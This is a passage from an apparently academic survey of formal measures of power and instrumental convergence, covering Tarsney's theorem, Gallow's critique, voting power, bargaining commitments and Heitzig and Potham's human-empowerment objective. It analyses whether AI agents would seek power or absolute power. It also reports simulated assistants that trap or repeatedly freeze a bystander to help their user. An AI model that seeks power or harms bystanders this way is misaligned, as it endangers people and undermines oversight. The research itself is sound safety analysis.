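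Turner had already become more critical of his first approach. Turner and Tadepalli cite his 2022 argument that reward does not necessarily become a trained agent's goal. Many reinforcement-learning methods use rewards to adjust the network during training, but the resulting policy need not try to maximise reward in new situations. By 2023, Turner considered his account of the optimal-policy results technically correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He preferred the later work on retargetability, where the reward function is an input to training and the question is how the trained agent's behaviour would change with it.

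## No complete ranking by power predicts choice: Tarsney's theorem

Turner and colleagues' theorems leave some pairs of states unranked, and they apply only to agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney proves that no definition of power gives a complete ranking that predicts an agent's choices if we know nothing about the agent's goals. For any complete ranking, there are two situations and a population of agents whose choices do not fit it.

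### Decision trees and random agents

Tarsney models a situation as a finite decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points and chance determines it at others, until the agent reaches one of at least three final outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice, so each strategy produces a lottery over the outcomes. The agent can also randomise between strategies. The set of lotteries available in a tree takes the place of the graduate's option set.

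The agent gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximises expected utility. At each choice, it moves to the part of the tree that offers it the best lottery, and it picks at random if there is a tie. Since we do not know the utilities, Tarsney treats them as a random draw from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment of utilities more or less likely.
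- It is regular, so every range of possible assignments, however narrow, has some probability.
- It is almost surely non-uniform, so there is zero probability that the agent values all outcomes equally. Such an agent would have no goals.

The utilities need not be independent or uniformly distributed, because Tarsney thinks ignorance about an agent's goals does not justify these further assumptions.

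A ranking of trees is instrumentally convergent if it predicts which of two trees a random agent will choose. It is weakly convergent if, whenever one tree ranks at least as high as another, the agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose a tree that ranks strictly higher, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher-ranked tree with probability 1. Each definition requires the claim to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

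When chance plays no part, the counting rule is a complete ranking that predicts choice. Suppose a graduate must choose between {b,c,d} and {a,b}, and we know nothing about her tastes except that she likes no two jobs equally. By symmetry, each of the four jobs is equally likely to be her favourite. She picks {b,c,d} if her favourite is c or d, and {a,b} if it is a. If it is b, she is equally likely to pick either set. She therefore picks {b,c,d} with probability 62.5 per cent. In general, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger of two sets, and equally likely to choose either if they are the same size. The difficulty arises only when an agent can influence the odds of an outcome without fully determining them.

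### Four definitions of more power

Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, and defines this precisely in four ways. The simplest is inclusion, under which one tree gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. This relation is strictly convergent because no agent prefers the less powerful tree, while the extra lottery is best for some goals, and regularity gives those goals positive probability. It is not absolutely convergent, because an agent whose favourite lottery is in both trees is indifferent between them.

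Interiority is a stricter condition, requiring every lottery in the weaker tree to lie in the interior of the stronger tree's set of lotteries. In the stronger tree, the agent could therefore shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. An agent with any preference between outcomes wants to make some such shift, so it chooses the stronger tree with probability 1.

Suppose one agency assigns three jobs with equal probability, while another lets the graduate raise one job of her choice to a probability of 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. If she values one job at 1 and the others at 0, the second agency is worth 0.6 to her and the first 0.33. If she values two jobs at 1 and the third at 0, the second is worth 0.8 and the first 0.67. Whatever her tastes, she would choose the second agency over the first even if trying to use it carried a chance below one in six of being given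 her worst job instead.

Inclusion and interiority apply to some of the goals that AI agents are commonly expected to share, such as survival and gaining information. Destroying an agent leaves only one lottery, whatever happens without it. If the agent could produce the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival offers at least as much power. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore it and act as it would have anyway. But most real actions close off some possibilities, and Tarsney accepts that these two relations will rarely if ever rank an agent's real options.

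Tarsney compares more pairs of trees by ignoring the identity of the outcomes. Under relabelled inclusion, tree A offers at least as much power as tree B if some relabelling of the outcomes turns every lottery in B into a lottery in A. A offers more power than B if A also contains lotteries that this relabelling doesn't produce from B.

Spare lotteries do not always attract more agents. In Tarsney's counterexample, written here with jobs, the first tree offers only the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), which gives the probabilities of a, b and c in that order. The second tree offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping a and b turns the first tree's lottery into (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which leaves (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) spare, so the second tree has more power. But the two trees are equally likely to be chosen, because agents who prefer a to b choose the first, agents who prefer b to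 a choose the second, and these groups are equally likely. The spare lottery appeals only to agents who would have chosen the second tree without it.

Relabelled interiority avoids this by requiring the relabelled copy to lie in the interior of the stronger tree's set. With this extra room, some agents who would otherwise have slightly preferred the weaker tree prefer the stronger one, which makes the stronger tree more likely to be chosen.

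| Relation | What the stronger tree offers | Tarsney's result |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the weaker tree, and more | Strictly convergent |
| Interiority | Every lottery in the weaker tree, with room around each | Absolutely convergent |
| Relabelled inclusion | A relabelled copy of every lottery, and more | Weakly convergent only |
| Relabelled interiority | A relabelled copy of every lottery, with room around each | Strictly convergent |

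However, the last two results hold only for some relabellings. Tarsney's proofs assume that a random agent is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or any relabelled version of it. This assumption holds when the relabelling swaps outcomes in pairs, by Turner and colleagues' pairing argument, but it can fail when three outcomes change places in a circle.

The lotteries (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) give equal power by relabelled inclusion, because the second just moves a's probability to b, b's to c and c's to a. An agent that values only one job prefers the first lottery if that job is a, and the second if it is b or c. In a population made up almost entirely of such agents, about two thirds choose the second, so relabelled inclusion is not even weakly convergent. Adding a small region of lotteries around the first would give that option more power by relabelled interiority, but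 still only about a third would choose it.

Allowing only swaps repairs both results but makes the relations intransitive. Swapping a and b turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and swapping a and c turns that into (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). Each swap produces a tie, but the first and last lotteries should not tie.

Tarsney released the paper as a preprint in June 2025 and listed it as under review in a CV from that August. The paper's main negative result, the incompleteness theorem, does not depend on the two results that need repair.

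### Situations S and T

The proof needs only two situations. With three jobs, they are:

- Situation S lets the agent rule out one job. A fair coin toss then decides between the other two.
- Situation T lets the agent raise one job to a probability of 3/5, and leaves the others at 1/5 each.

S is better for avoiding a bad outcome, and T for obtaining a good one. An easy-to-please agent, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, rules out the bad job in S and gets an expected utility of 1, compared with 0.8 in T. A hard-to-please agent, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, gets 0.5 in S and 0.6 in T.

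For any other agent, rescale the utilities so that the best job is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, and let m be the value of the middle job. In S, the agent rules out the worst job and gets (1 + m)/2. In T, it raises the best job and gets (3 + m)/5. It prefers S exactly when

(1 + m)/2 > (3 + m)/5.

Multiplying both sides by 10 gives 5 + 5m > 6 + 2m, so m > 1/3. The agent prefers S if its middle utility lies more than a third of the way from its worst to its best.

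Suppose 90 per cent of agents in an easy-to-please population have utilities of 1, 1 and 0 in a random order, and 90 per cent of agents in a hard-to-please population have utilities of 1, 0 and 0 in a random order. The remaining 10 per cent of each population have utilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, which makes both distributions regular. For this 10 per cent, m is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so two thirds choose S. Overall, about 97 per cent of the easy-to-please population and about 7 per cent of the hard-to-please population choose S.

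A complete ranking must place S above T, place T above S or treat them as tied. Placing S higher fails for the hard-to-please population, and placing T higher fails for the easy-to-please one. A tie fails for both, because it requires the two situations to be equally likely to be chosen. Therefore, no complete ranking is even weakly convergent. The proof does not use transitivity, so the result also holds for intransitive rankings.

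The same construction works with any larger number n of outcomes. In S, the agent rules out one outcome and the others are equally likely. In T, one outcome has probability 3/(n + 2) and each of the others has 1/(n + 2). The theorem fails with only two outcomes, because symmetry ensures that half of all agents want each outcome, so the choice of distribution makes no difference.

None of the four power relations ranks S and T. Neither set of lotteries contains the other, since only S includes lotteries that give some job zero probability and only T includes lotteries that give some job a probability above 1/2. Relabelling the jobs can't change this because it leaves both sets unchanged. Weights on different goals would settle the comparison, as with the graduate's uncertain tastes in Kreps's model, but we can't derive those weights from our ignorance of the agent's goals.

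### What numerical measures assume

Numerical measures rank S and T anyway, and four quite different ones all favour S:

| Measure | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Average best value, with independent uniform utilities | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| Average power over all events | 0.6875 | 0.65 |
| Empowerment | 0.58 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Share of all possible lotteries that the agent can produce | 25% | 16% |

Yet about 93 per cent of the hard-to-please population choose T. To predict what the agent will choose, each measure has to describe more than what the agent can do.

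The average best value, which follows the same idea as POWER, rests on an explicit assumption about agents' utilities. If utilities are independent and uniform, the best, middle and worst of three jobs are worth 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on average. S therefore averages (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625, and T averages (3 × 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25)/5 = 0.6. Two thirds of these agents choose S, so the measure correctly predicts what most agents choose under this assumption.

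The average power over events is an example that Tarsney considers, and its assumption is harder to see. An event is any set of outcomes, such as getting either a or b. For each event, we find the highest probability that the agent can give it, then average over all the events. In S, the agent can give any single job a probability of 1/2 and any pair of jobs a probability of 1. In T, these figures are 3/5 and 4/5. Both averages also include the event of getting any of the three jobs, which has probability 1, and the empty event, which has probability 0:

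- S scores (3 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 + 1 + 0)/8 = 0.6875.
- T scores (3 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 + 1 + 0)/8 = 0.65.

This measure seems not to mention goals at all. But the probability of an event is also the expected utility of an agent that values every outcome in the event at 1 and every other outcome at 0. Giving all events equal weight is the same as tossing a fair coin to decide whether each job is worth 1 or 0. If each job instead has a probability q of being worth 1, the score for S minus the score for T is

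3q(1 − q)(0.3q − 0.1).

T therefore scores higher whenever q is positive but below 1/3, which is when good outcomes are rare. A score based on the goals a person can attain likewise requires a weight for each goal.

As with POWER, an average does not predict choice even when it is taken over the correct distribution. Suppose 60 per cent of agents are hard to please and 40 per cent are easy to please. S then averages 0.7 and T averages 0.68, but 60 per cent of the agents choose T.

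If agents are as likely to be easy to please as hard to please, in the sense that m and 1 − m are equally likely, then S is always at least as likely to be chosen as T. But this assumption does not rank every pair of situations. Suppose situation U lets the agent enter either S or T, while situation W lets it assign probabilities of 58, 40 and 2 per cent to the three jobs in any order. An agent prefers W if m is between 0.1 and 0.8, and otherwise prefers U. If utilities are independent and uniform, 70 per cent of agents choose W. If they are still independent but each is equally likely to be very close to 0 or very close to 1, at most about a quarter do, so ranking U and W requires some knowledge of how an agent's utilities are spread out.

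### Absolute power

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can always get its best outcome, so no agent prefers any other situation. Absolute power need not be power over other people. In Tarsney's example, friends who all like the same pizza toppings would each go along with any other suggestion, so each has absolute power over the order.

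An agent may take large risks to gain absolute power, but how large depends on its goals and current position. Suppose it can gamble for absolute power and gets its worst outcome if it fails. The table shows the highest chance of failure it would accept.

| Current position | Hard to please | Easy to please |
|---|---|---|
| S | 50% | 0% |
| T | 40% | 20% |

The easy-to-please agent in S has nothing to gain, because it can already guarantee a good outcome. Tarsney allows for such cases by saying that absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very serious downsides.

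Real agents are unlikely to have complete control, so the argument also has to work for near-absolute power. Tarsney points out that a small loss of control only slightly changes expected utility. Suppose an agent can give any job a probability of 0.99, with 0.005 left for each of the others. It prefers this power to S if m is below about 0.99. An easy-to-please agent still prefers S, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 0.995. A population dominated by such agents would mostly choose S, so no weakly convergent ranking places even near-absolute power above S. But these agents would lose very little by choosing near-absolute power, so a small inducement could change their choice.

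Whether this matters for AI depends on what future agents can achieve. If one agent could gain control of nearly everything, the gaps in the power ranking might barely affect what we should expect it to do. If future agents instead share the world with many other powerful agents, seeking power will carry risks and close off options such as a quiet, private life. Tarsney thinks we could then predict relatively little from instrumental convergence. He still regards even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power as more than enough reason to worry.

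### Gallow's doubts

In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) had already used decision theory to question how far agents with random desires would converge on the same means. Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing, given the downsides of pursuing it and the risk of failure. The same distinction applies in Tarsney's framework: if an agent has to risk a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position, the resulting tree may no longer rank above the alternative.

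Gallow also warns against defining power so that it is useful by definition. If power means a costless ability to achieve one's ends, it is valuable only in the sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney accepts that the results for inclusion and interiority are mathematically elementary, but replies that they are still informative, because they imply that agents may take risks to gain power and they cover more specific goals such as survival and information.

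A deeper disagreement is about what counts as an outcome. Gallow thinks outcomes should record what the agent did to bring them about. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to take over the world, even if taking over would help it later. But if outcomes include what the agent did, two different actions never lead to the same outcome, and neither can offer all the lotteries the other offers. Sen's redescription of *The Times* under a ban had the same effect.

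This seriously weakens Tarsney's positive results. Inclusion no longer applies to any choice between two actions. Neither form of interiority applies either, because an agent that has taken one action cannot give any probability to outcomes that record a different one. Only relabelled inclusion remains, and it is weakly convergent at best. Tarsney offers a partial answer: if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. Agents might therefore still choose power more often than not, although no choice would be certain. Tarsney leaves a full treatment of such preferences to later work.

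The incompleteness theorem still holds after this change. Suppose S and T each have three outcomes of their own, making six in total. If agents value exactly two of the six and are indifferent among the rest, 80 per cent of them choose T, but if they value all but one, 75 per cent choose S.

Gallow makes stronger assumptions about random desires than Tarsney does. All outcomes have the same expected value, each outcome's value is equally likely to be above or below this average by any given amount, and the values are independent. Gallow proves that for any two actions in a one-off decision, the agent is then just as likely to prefer one as the other. When there are more than two actions, some can still be likelier choices than others. If the values also follow a normal distribution, the agent favours actions that leave less to chance, as measured by

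√(Σ p²), where the sum is over the probabilities of the action's possible outcomes.

A certain outcome scores 1, a plan in S scores 0.71 and a plan in T scores 0.66. The expected utility of a higher-scoring action varies more across goals, so the action is more often the best and also more often the worst.

Gallow finds two other biases. Agents tend to preserve their own desires, and they favour actions that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent sees ten different prizes, one a day, and can take only one. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so the agent will probably wait.

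This last bias differs from a bias towards survival. In another example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death and choose again if it survives. Most of its plans begin by playing, so if its desires are random and it can commit to a plan, it will probably play. The example relies on treating the safe option in each round as a separate outcome with its own random value, much like the ten ways of counting sheep in Thorstad's Dreamland. An agent that valued all the safe endings equally would play only if it preferred death to them.

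Plans that seek power may be subject to two opposing biases, since they lead to more choices but also leave more to chance. In a discussion of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger and thought the question quite difficult. Tarsney's theorem suggests that a general answer is hard to find because which of two kinds of control an agent prefers can depend on details of its goals that we don't know.

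Later work has not restored a general link between power and choice. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that even preserving one's desires is a convergent goal, though Gallow considers it the most plausible of those commonly proposed. They argue that an agent does not, by abandoning a goal, fail to take the means to any goal it has. Tarsney's framework does not address this argument because it assumes that agents are certain their utilities will not change.

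*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) extends the earlier criticism of Turner and colleagues' theorems with Gallow's point that disempowering people might remove options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This does not contradict Tarsney, who defends only the claim that power is useful for many goals and does not show that real AI agents will have anything like random goals.

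Thorstad also doubts that they will. When asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. Thorstad takes this as evidence that language models understand human values well enough to avoid such crude mistakes. But a good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had the power to act.

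## Option sets when other agents also choose

Tarsney's decision trees include chance but only one agent. In most real situations, what one person can get also depends on what other people do. Suppose the graduate and two classmates, Ben and Cleo, compete for jobs a, b and c. Ben picks first, the graduate picks second, and Cleo gets the remaining job. The graduate can choose from {b,c} if Ben takes a, from {a,c} if he takes b, and from {a,b} if he takes c. The set of all jobs she might get, {a,b,c}, overstates her options because she never has all three at once. But no job is available to her whatever Ben does, so counting only guaranteed jobs gives the empty set, which understates her options because she can always choose between two jobs.

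Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, define her option set by holding the other people's behaviour fixed. They study mechanisms, which are procedures that turn everyone's reported preferences into an outcome. Let φ be the mechanism and Q the list of everyone else's reports. Her option set is then

M(Q) = {φ(R,Q) : R is any preference she might report}.

If Ben reports a as his favourite, her set is {b,c}. The definition ignores differences she could never care about, such as which job Cleo gets.

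They consider only strategy-proof mechanisms, in which honest reporting is optimal whatever the others report. Picking in turn is strategy-proof if the procedure picks each person's job from her reported ranking. It is then reasonable to hold Ben's report fixed, because he has no reason to change it in response to hers.

### Larger sets and better outcomes

Peter Hammond showed in 1979 that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when it always gives each person the best option in her option set. Basteck and Lojkine use this result to compare mechanisms. They call one mechanism better than another if it never gives anyone a worse outcome and sometimes gives someone a better one. They prove that one mechanism is better in this sense exactly when everyone's option set under it always contains her set under the other, and someone's set is sometimes strictly larger.

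The theorem needs a richness condition: for every outcome that could matter to a person, she might have preferences that rank it strictly first. The main steps of the proof are short:

1. If the new set contains the old one, its best option is at least as good. Since the mechanism gives her the best option, she can't be worse off.
2. Conversely, suppose the new mechanism is never worse for her, but for some reports by the others, only the old one lets her get job c. By the richness condition, c might be her clear favourite. The old mechanism would then give her c and the new one something worse, which is a contradiction.

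The second step fails without richness. Suppose the graduate might rank a or b first, but never c. A mechanism that gives her whichever of a and b she prefers is better for her than one that always gives her c, even though {a,b} does not contain {c}.

For a single person, this comparison is Foster's unanimity ranking with a list of tastes in which every option is the favourite under at least one taste. That ranking can compare two sets only if one contains the other. The theorem therefore justifies set inclusion in terms of welfare, but it leaves most pairs of mechanisms unranked. For example, if Ben and the graduate swap places in the picking order, one gains and the other loses.

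Inclusion also rarely allows us to compare two people. If the graduate can choose from {b,c} and a student elsewhere is offered only {a}, neither set contains the other. Basteck and Lojkine therefore fall back on counting. They show that if all strict rankings of the outcomes are equally likely, the person with more options has at least as good a chance of getting one of her top r outcomes, for every r. With four possible jobs, the chances are:

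| Jobs in her set | Gets her favourite | Gets one of her top two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

As with POWER, counting reappears because we assumed we don't know what people want. If we know that almost everyone prefers a, the student with {a} is probably better off than the graduate with {b,c}. Basteck and Lojkine also make only limited progress on the problem of the blue and red cars. They count the two cars as one option if no preference the person might have distinguishes them, but still as two for anyone who might care about colour.

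### Voting power

The same definition covers voting. Suppose three people vote Yes or No on a proposal. One voter's option set depends on the other two votes and on the rule:

| The other two votes | Majority rule | Yes only if all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Both Yes | {Yes} | {Yes, No} |
| One Yes, one No | {Yes, No} | {No} |
| Both No | {No} | {No} |

The middle row covers two of the four combinations of the others' votes, because either of them could be the one voting Yes. Under majority rule, the voter therefore has two options in half of the combinations. A voter with two options is decisive, meaning her vote determines the result. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power from 1965, is the share of combinations in which a voter is decisive. It is 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under the rule that requires agreement. If all combinations are equally likely, the expected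 size of her option set is 1 plus the index, or 1.5 and 1.25 respectively.

Majority rule gives the voter the larger set in the middle row and the smaller one in the top row, so neither rule gives her more freedom by inclusion. Basteck and Lojkine's theorem then implies that neither rule is better for everyone.

Counting options can also show that power is not proportional to votes. Suppose one person has two votes, two others have one each, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. The person with two votes is decisive unless both others vote No, so her index is 3/4. Each of the others is decisive only when the person with two votes votes Yes and the remaining voter votes No, so each has an index of 1/4, a third of hers, despite having half as many votes.

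These figures depend on how likely each combination is. Suppose instead that each person votes Yes with the same unknown probability p, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Under majority rule, the chance that the other two disagree is 2p(1 − p), which averages 1/3. This average is the Shapley–Shubik index, another standard measure, and the expected size of the set falls to 1.33. When people tend to agree, more of them get the result they want but each is less often decisive, as in a unanimous vote, where every voter gets her way but has only one option.

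Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler object to such measures because they see power as a property of the rules, which should not depend on anyone's preferences. Basteck and Lojkine reply that they hold only the other people's preferences fixed. They still vary the voter's own, so they measure what she could bring about rather than what she gets. I find this convincing, since her vote gives her no influence today if the other two have already settled the result, even if the rules would have let her change it had they voted differently. Someone who wants to judge the rules alone can still average over the others' preferences, as the two indices do.

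### Freedom and power over others

A person's report can also change what other people get. Basteck and Lojkine call her influence over her own outcome her freedom, and measure her power over others by the outcomes she can produce for them. In the job example, suppose the graduate and Cleo both prefer a to b and b to c:

| Ben takes | The graduate gets | Cleo gets |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | c |
| b | a | c |
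| c | a | b |

Ben has a freedom of 3, because he can take any job. His power over the graduate is 2, because he can cause her to get a or b. His power over both classmates together is 3, since each of his choices gives them a different pair of jobs.

Ben's freedom and his power over the others are equal because he can't change his own job without changing theirs, or theirs without changing his own. Basteck and Lojkine prove that the two numbers are always equal under these conditions. They differ if, for example, Ben's second choice determines whether the graduate or Cleo picks next. He could then bring about any of six assignments of jobs to himself and his classmates, but still only three outcomes for himself.

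Freedom is also scarce when people compete for jobs. Some rules for assigning n jobs to n people leave no trade that would benefit everyone involved and can't be manipulated by any group. If all rankings are equally likely, the average option set under every such rule has (n + 1)/2 members, or 2 when there are three people. Because the average is the same under all these rules, switching between them can give one person more expected freedom only if someone else gets less.

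These rules can still distribute freedom very differently. In top trading cycles, everyone starts with one job and points to the person who has the job they want most. Whenever the pointing forms a closed loop, the people in it trade and leave, and the rest repeat the process. With four or more people, this is the only rule of this kind that lets each person choose from all the jobs for some reports by the others. But it also sometimes lets one person cause another to get any of the n jobs.

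Picking jobs in a fixed order limits people's power over each other, because nobody can ever switch another person between more than two jobs. The only other rules with this property are variants in which two people share the initial ownership of the jobs. With three or more people, the last person in the order never has a choice under any of these rules. So with at least four people, no rule can both give everyone a chance of complete freedom and keep each person's power over any other to this minimum.

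### Giving up options to get a better deal

Outside strategy-proof mechanisms, other people may respond to a change in someone's options. Suppose the graduate wants a used car worth $10,000 to her, and the seller would accept $5,000 or more. They would normally settle on $7,500. If she can make a binding promise not to pay more than $5,000, and the seller can verify it, his best response is to sell at $5,000. She has given up options and gained $2,500, which seems to contradict monotonicity.

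Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a way to make such a promise binding. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he would refuse it, and the seller must choose between selling for $16,000 and not selling.

I think the graduate's promise is better described as changing the game than as making her better off with fewer options. Suppose the seller names a price and she accepts or refuses. Before her promise, she could have the car for $7,500 or no car. Afterwards, she can have it for $5,000 or no car. Neither set contains the other, so monotonicity doesn't apply, and the best-option rule correctly ranks the second set higher. A price she was willing to pay was an option only if the seller offered it.

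If the seller doesn't know about the promise, he still asks for $7,500. She must now refuse, so her only remaining option is to have no car, and she is worse off. The promise doesn't change the seller's behaviour, so monotonicity gives the right answer. Schelling likewise describes a commitment as a needless surrender of flexibility if the seller cannot see it.

Game theorists model commitment in the same way. *Commitment games* (Renou 2009) studies two-stage games in which players first restrict their own strategies and then play the resulting game. In *Bilateral commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou 2009), two players gradually rule out actions. In the full two-stage game, the ability to make a promise is an extra option in the first stage, so the graduate gains by having more options in that stage and fewer in the second.

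However, monotonicity isn't safe in the larger game either, because opportunities to commit can also hurt. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, consider a firm that publicly commits to a range of output before it and a rival choose their exact quantities. If it can decline to commit, it is sure of at least its lowest equilibrium profit without commitment. In one of their examples, it must choose between two ranges:

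- Without any commitment, the firm's profit is 0.124 in equilibrium.
- If it commits to the lower of the two ranges, which runs from 1/8 to 1/3, its profit is 0.081.
- If it commits to the range that contains all other quantities, one possible equilibrium gives it only 0.024.

A firm that expects the last of these outcomes will choose the lower range and earn about a third less than it would have without commitment.

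A commitment can also fail because the other side makes one too. If Schelling's seller has already bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale. In some games, no commitment of this kind helps. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a player who gives up the option of defecting only makes herself easier to exploit. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that no commitment by one player alone leads both to cooperate.

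Comparing a player's available actions before and after a change is therefore not enough to tell whether she is better off. A measure of empowerment that holds the seller's behaviour fixed would count the graduate's promise as a loss of power, even though the promise gets her a better deal. Basteck and Lojkine avoid the problem by considering only strategy-proof mechanisms, and leave to later work the cases in which others adapt.

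### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that gives one person more options may take options away from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests this in simulations with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal, then get a new one. The researchers trained the assistant either to increase the user's effective empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal, and neither objective included the bystander.

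They measured empowerment over three steps, and compared the bystander's total over a run with its total when the assistant acted at random. If the total was lower with the trained assistant, they counted the bystander as disempowered. They generated 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant:

| What the assistant can do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained on user's goal |
|---|---|---|
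| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner, because moving the box that blocked it would not have helped the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when it tried to move near the user. The researchers suggest that this was less common under the empowerment objective because their estimate of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

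These rates count any drop, however small, so an assistant that was equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score about 50 per cent. Only the 96 per cent rate is far above that, so most of the rates are less alarming than they look. The objective clearly matters for the two most capable assistants, where the differences between the columns are statistically significant, but the empowerment objective did better in both cases.

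The layouts are also unusual, because the program that generated them placed boxes around the user at the start. The rates therefore don't measure how often ordinary assistance harms bystanders. The estimates of empowerment also vary only the first of the three actions and assume that everyone moves at random afterwards. They measure how confined the bystander is, but not whether the assistant will keep getting in its way.

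Yang and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for harm. Suppose the trained assistant is more likely than the random one to choose actions that help the user and hurt the bystander. The bystander is then disempowered if the resulting losses exceed its gains from everything else the assistant does differently. The condition follows almost directly from adding up gains and losses, but it explains why the same layout can be harmless under one objective and harmful under another.

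In a separate test with 110 layouts, the user and the bystander had to collect a key before entering their goals. An assistant trained on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, so the rate depends heavily on the environment. Training the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and did not change it significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached its goals more often, but the user reached its own less often.

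## Human power as an objective for AI: Heitzig and Potham's measure

Training an assistant on the sum of two people's empowerment protects bystanders better than training it on one person's, but a large gain for one can still outweigh the loss of the other's last option. The sum also ignores what either person might want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an objective meant to avoid both problems. Under this objective, an AI system, which they call the robot, should maximise an aggregate of human power, defined as the ability to attain a wide range of goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived most of the formula from axioms.

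The robot needs a list of goals that a person might have, a model of how the world responds to actions, and a model of what she would do if she had each goal. It never tries to learn which goals people actually have, because Heitzig and Potham think that people's goals change and that behaviour doesn't reliably reveal them.

### Capability for a single goal

A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the graduate has job a. Her capability C for a goal follows three rules:

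- If she is already in one of the goal's states, C = 1.
- If the interaction has ended in any other state, C = 0.
- Otherwise, C = γ × E[C′], where C′ is her capability one step later and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1.

C is therefore a discounted probability of reaching the goal. At γ = 0.9, an 80 per cent chance of getting a job in two steps gives C = 0.8 × 0.81 ≈ 0.65.

The expectation assumes that she acts, and makes mistakes, as the robot's model predicts, whereas Turner and colleagues' POWER assumes the best possible policy. Six axioms restrict how C can depend on later capabilities, but they leave two functions unspecified. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest functions that work, and describe this choice as pragmatic.

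### Seven axioms for individual power

The next step combines her capabilities for all the goals into a single number, her individual power I. Heitzig and Potham impose seven axioms:

- I1 (neutrality): power depends on how many goals have each level of capability, and not on which goals they are.
- I2: power varies continuously with capability, and rises whenever her capability for any goal rises.
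- I3 (independence): if she is equally capable of attaining some goal in two situations, the level of that capability doesn't affect which situation gives her more power.
- I4: adding a goal that she cannot attain changes nothing.
- I5 (reliability): moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- I6 (delay invariance): discounting all her capabilities by the same factor doesn't change how situations rank.
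- I7 (additivity): if two parts of her life don't interact, and every goal combines a goal from each part, her power is the sum of her power in the two parts.

The formula follows in four steps:

1. By I1 to I4, power must have the form F(Σ f(C)), where f and F are increasing functions. Independence lets each goal contribute separately, neutrality makes f the same for every goal, and I4 sets f(0) to 0.
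2. I5 makes f curve upwards, so an extra point of capability counts for more when the goal is already likely.
3. I6 leaves three kinds of function: positive powers of C, negative powers and logarithms. The last two are undefined at C = 0, and some goals may be unattainable. Therefore f(C) = C^ζ, up to a constant factor, and I5 requires ζ to be above 1.
4. I7 makes F a logarithm, because F has to turn products into sums. Base 2 gives an answer in bits:

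I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, where the sum is over all the goals on the list.

The last step of the proof has a gap, because it assumes that her capability for a combined goal is the product of her capabilities for its two parts. That holds for independent probabilities, but discounting breaks it. Suppose she is certain to have a job and a flat one step from now. At γ = 0.9, each goal has a C of 0.9, and the product is 0.81. But both arrive in the same step, so the definition gives the combined goal a C of 0.9. The formula therefore violates I7 when γ is below 1. This doesn't affect how it ranks one person's situations, since taking a logarithm leaves their order unchanged.

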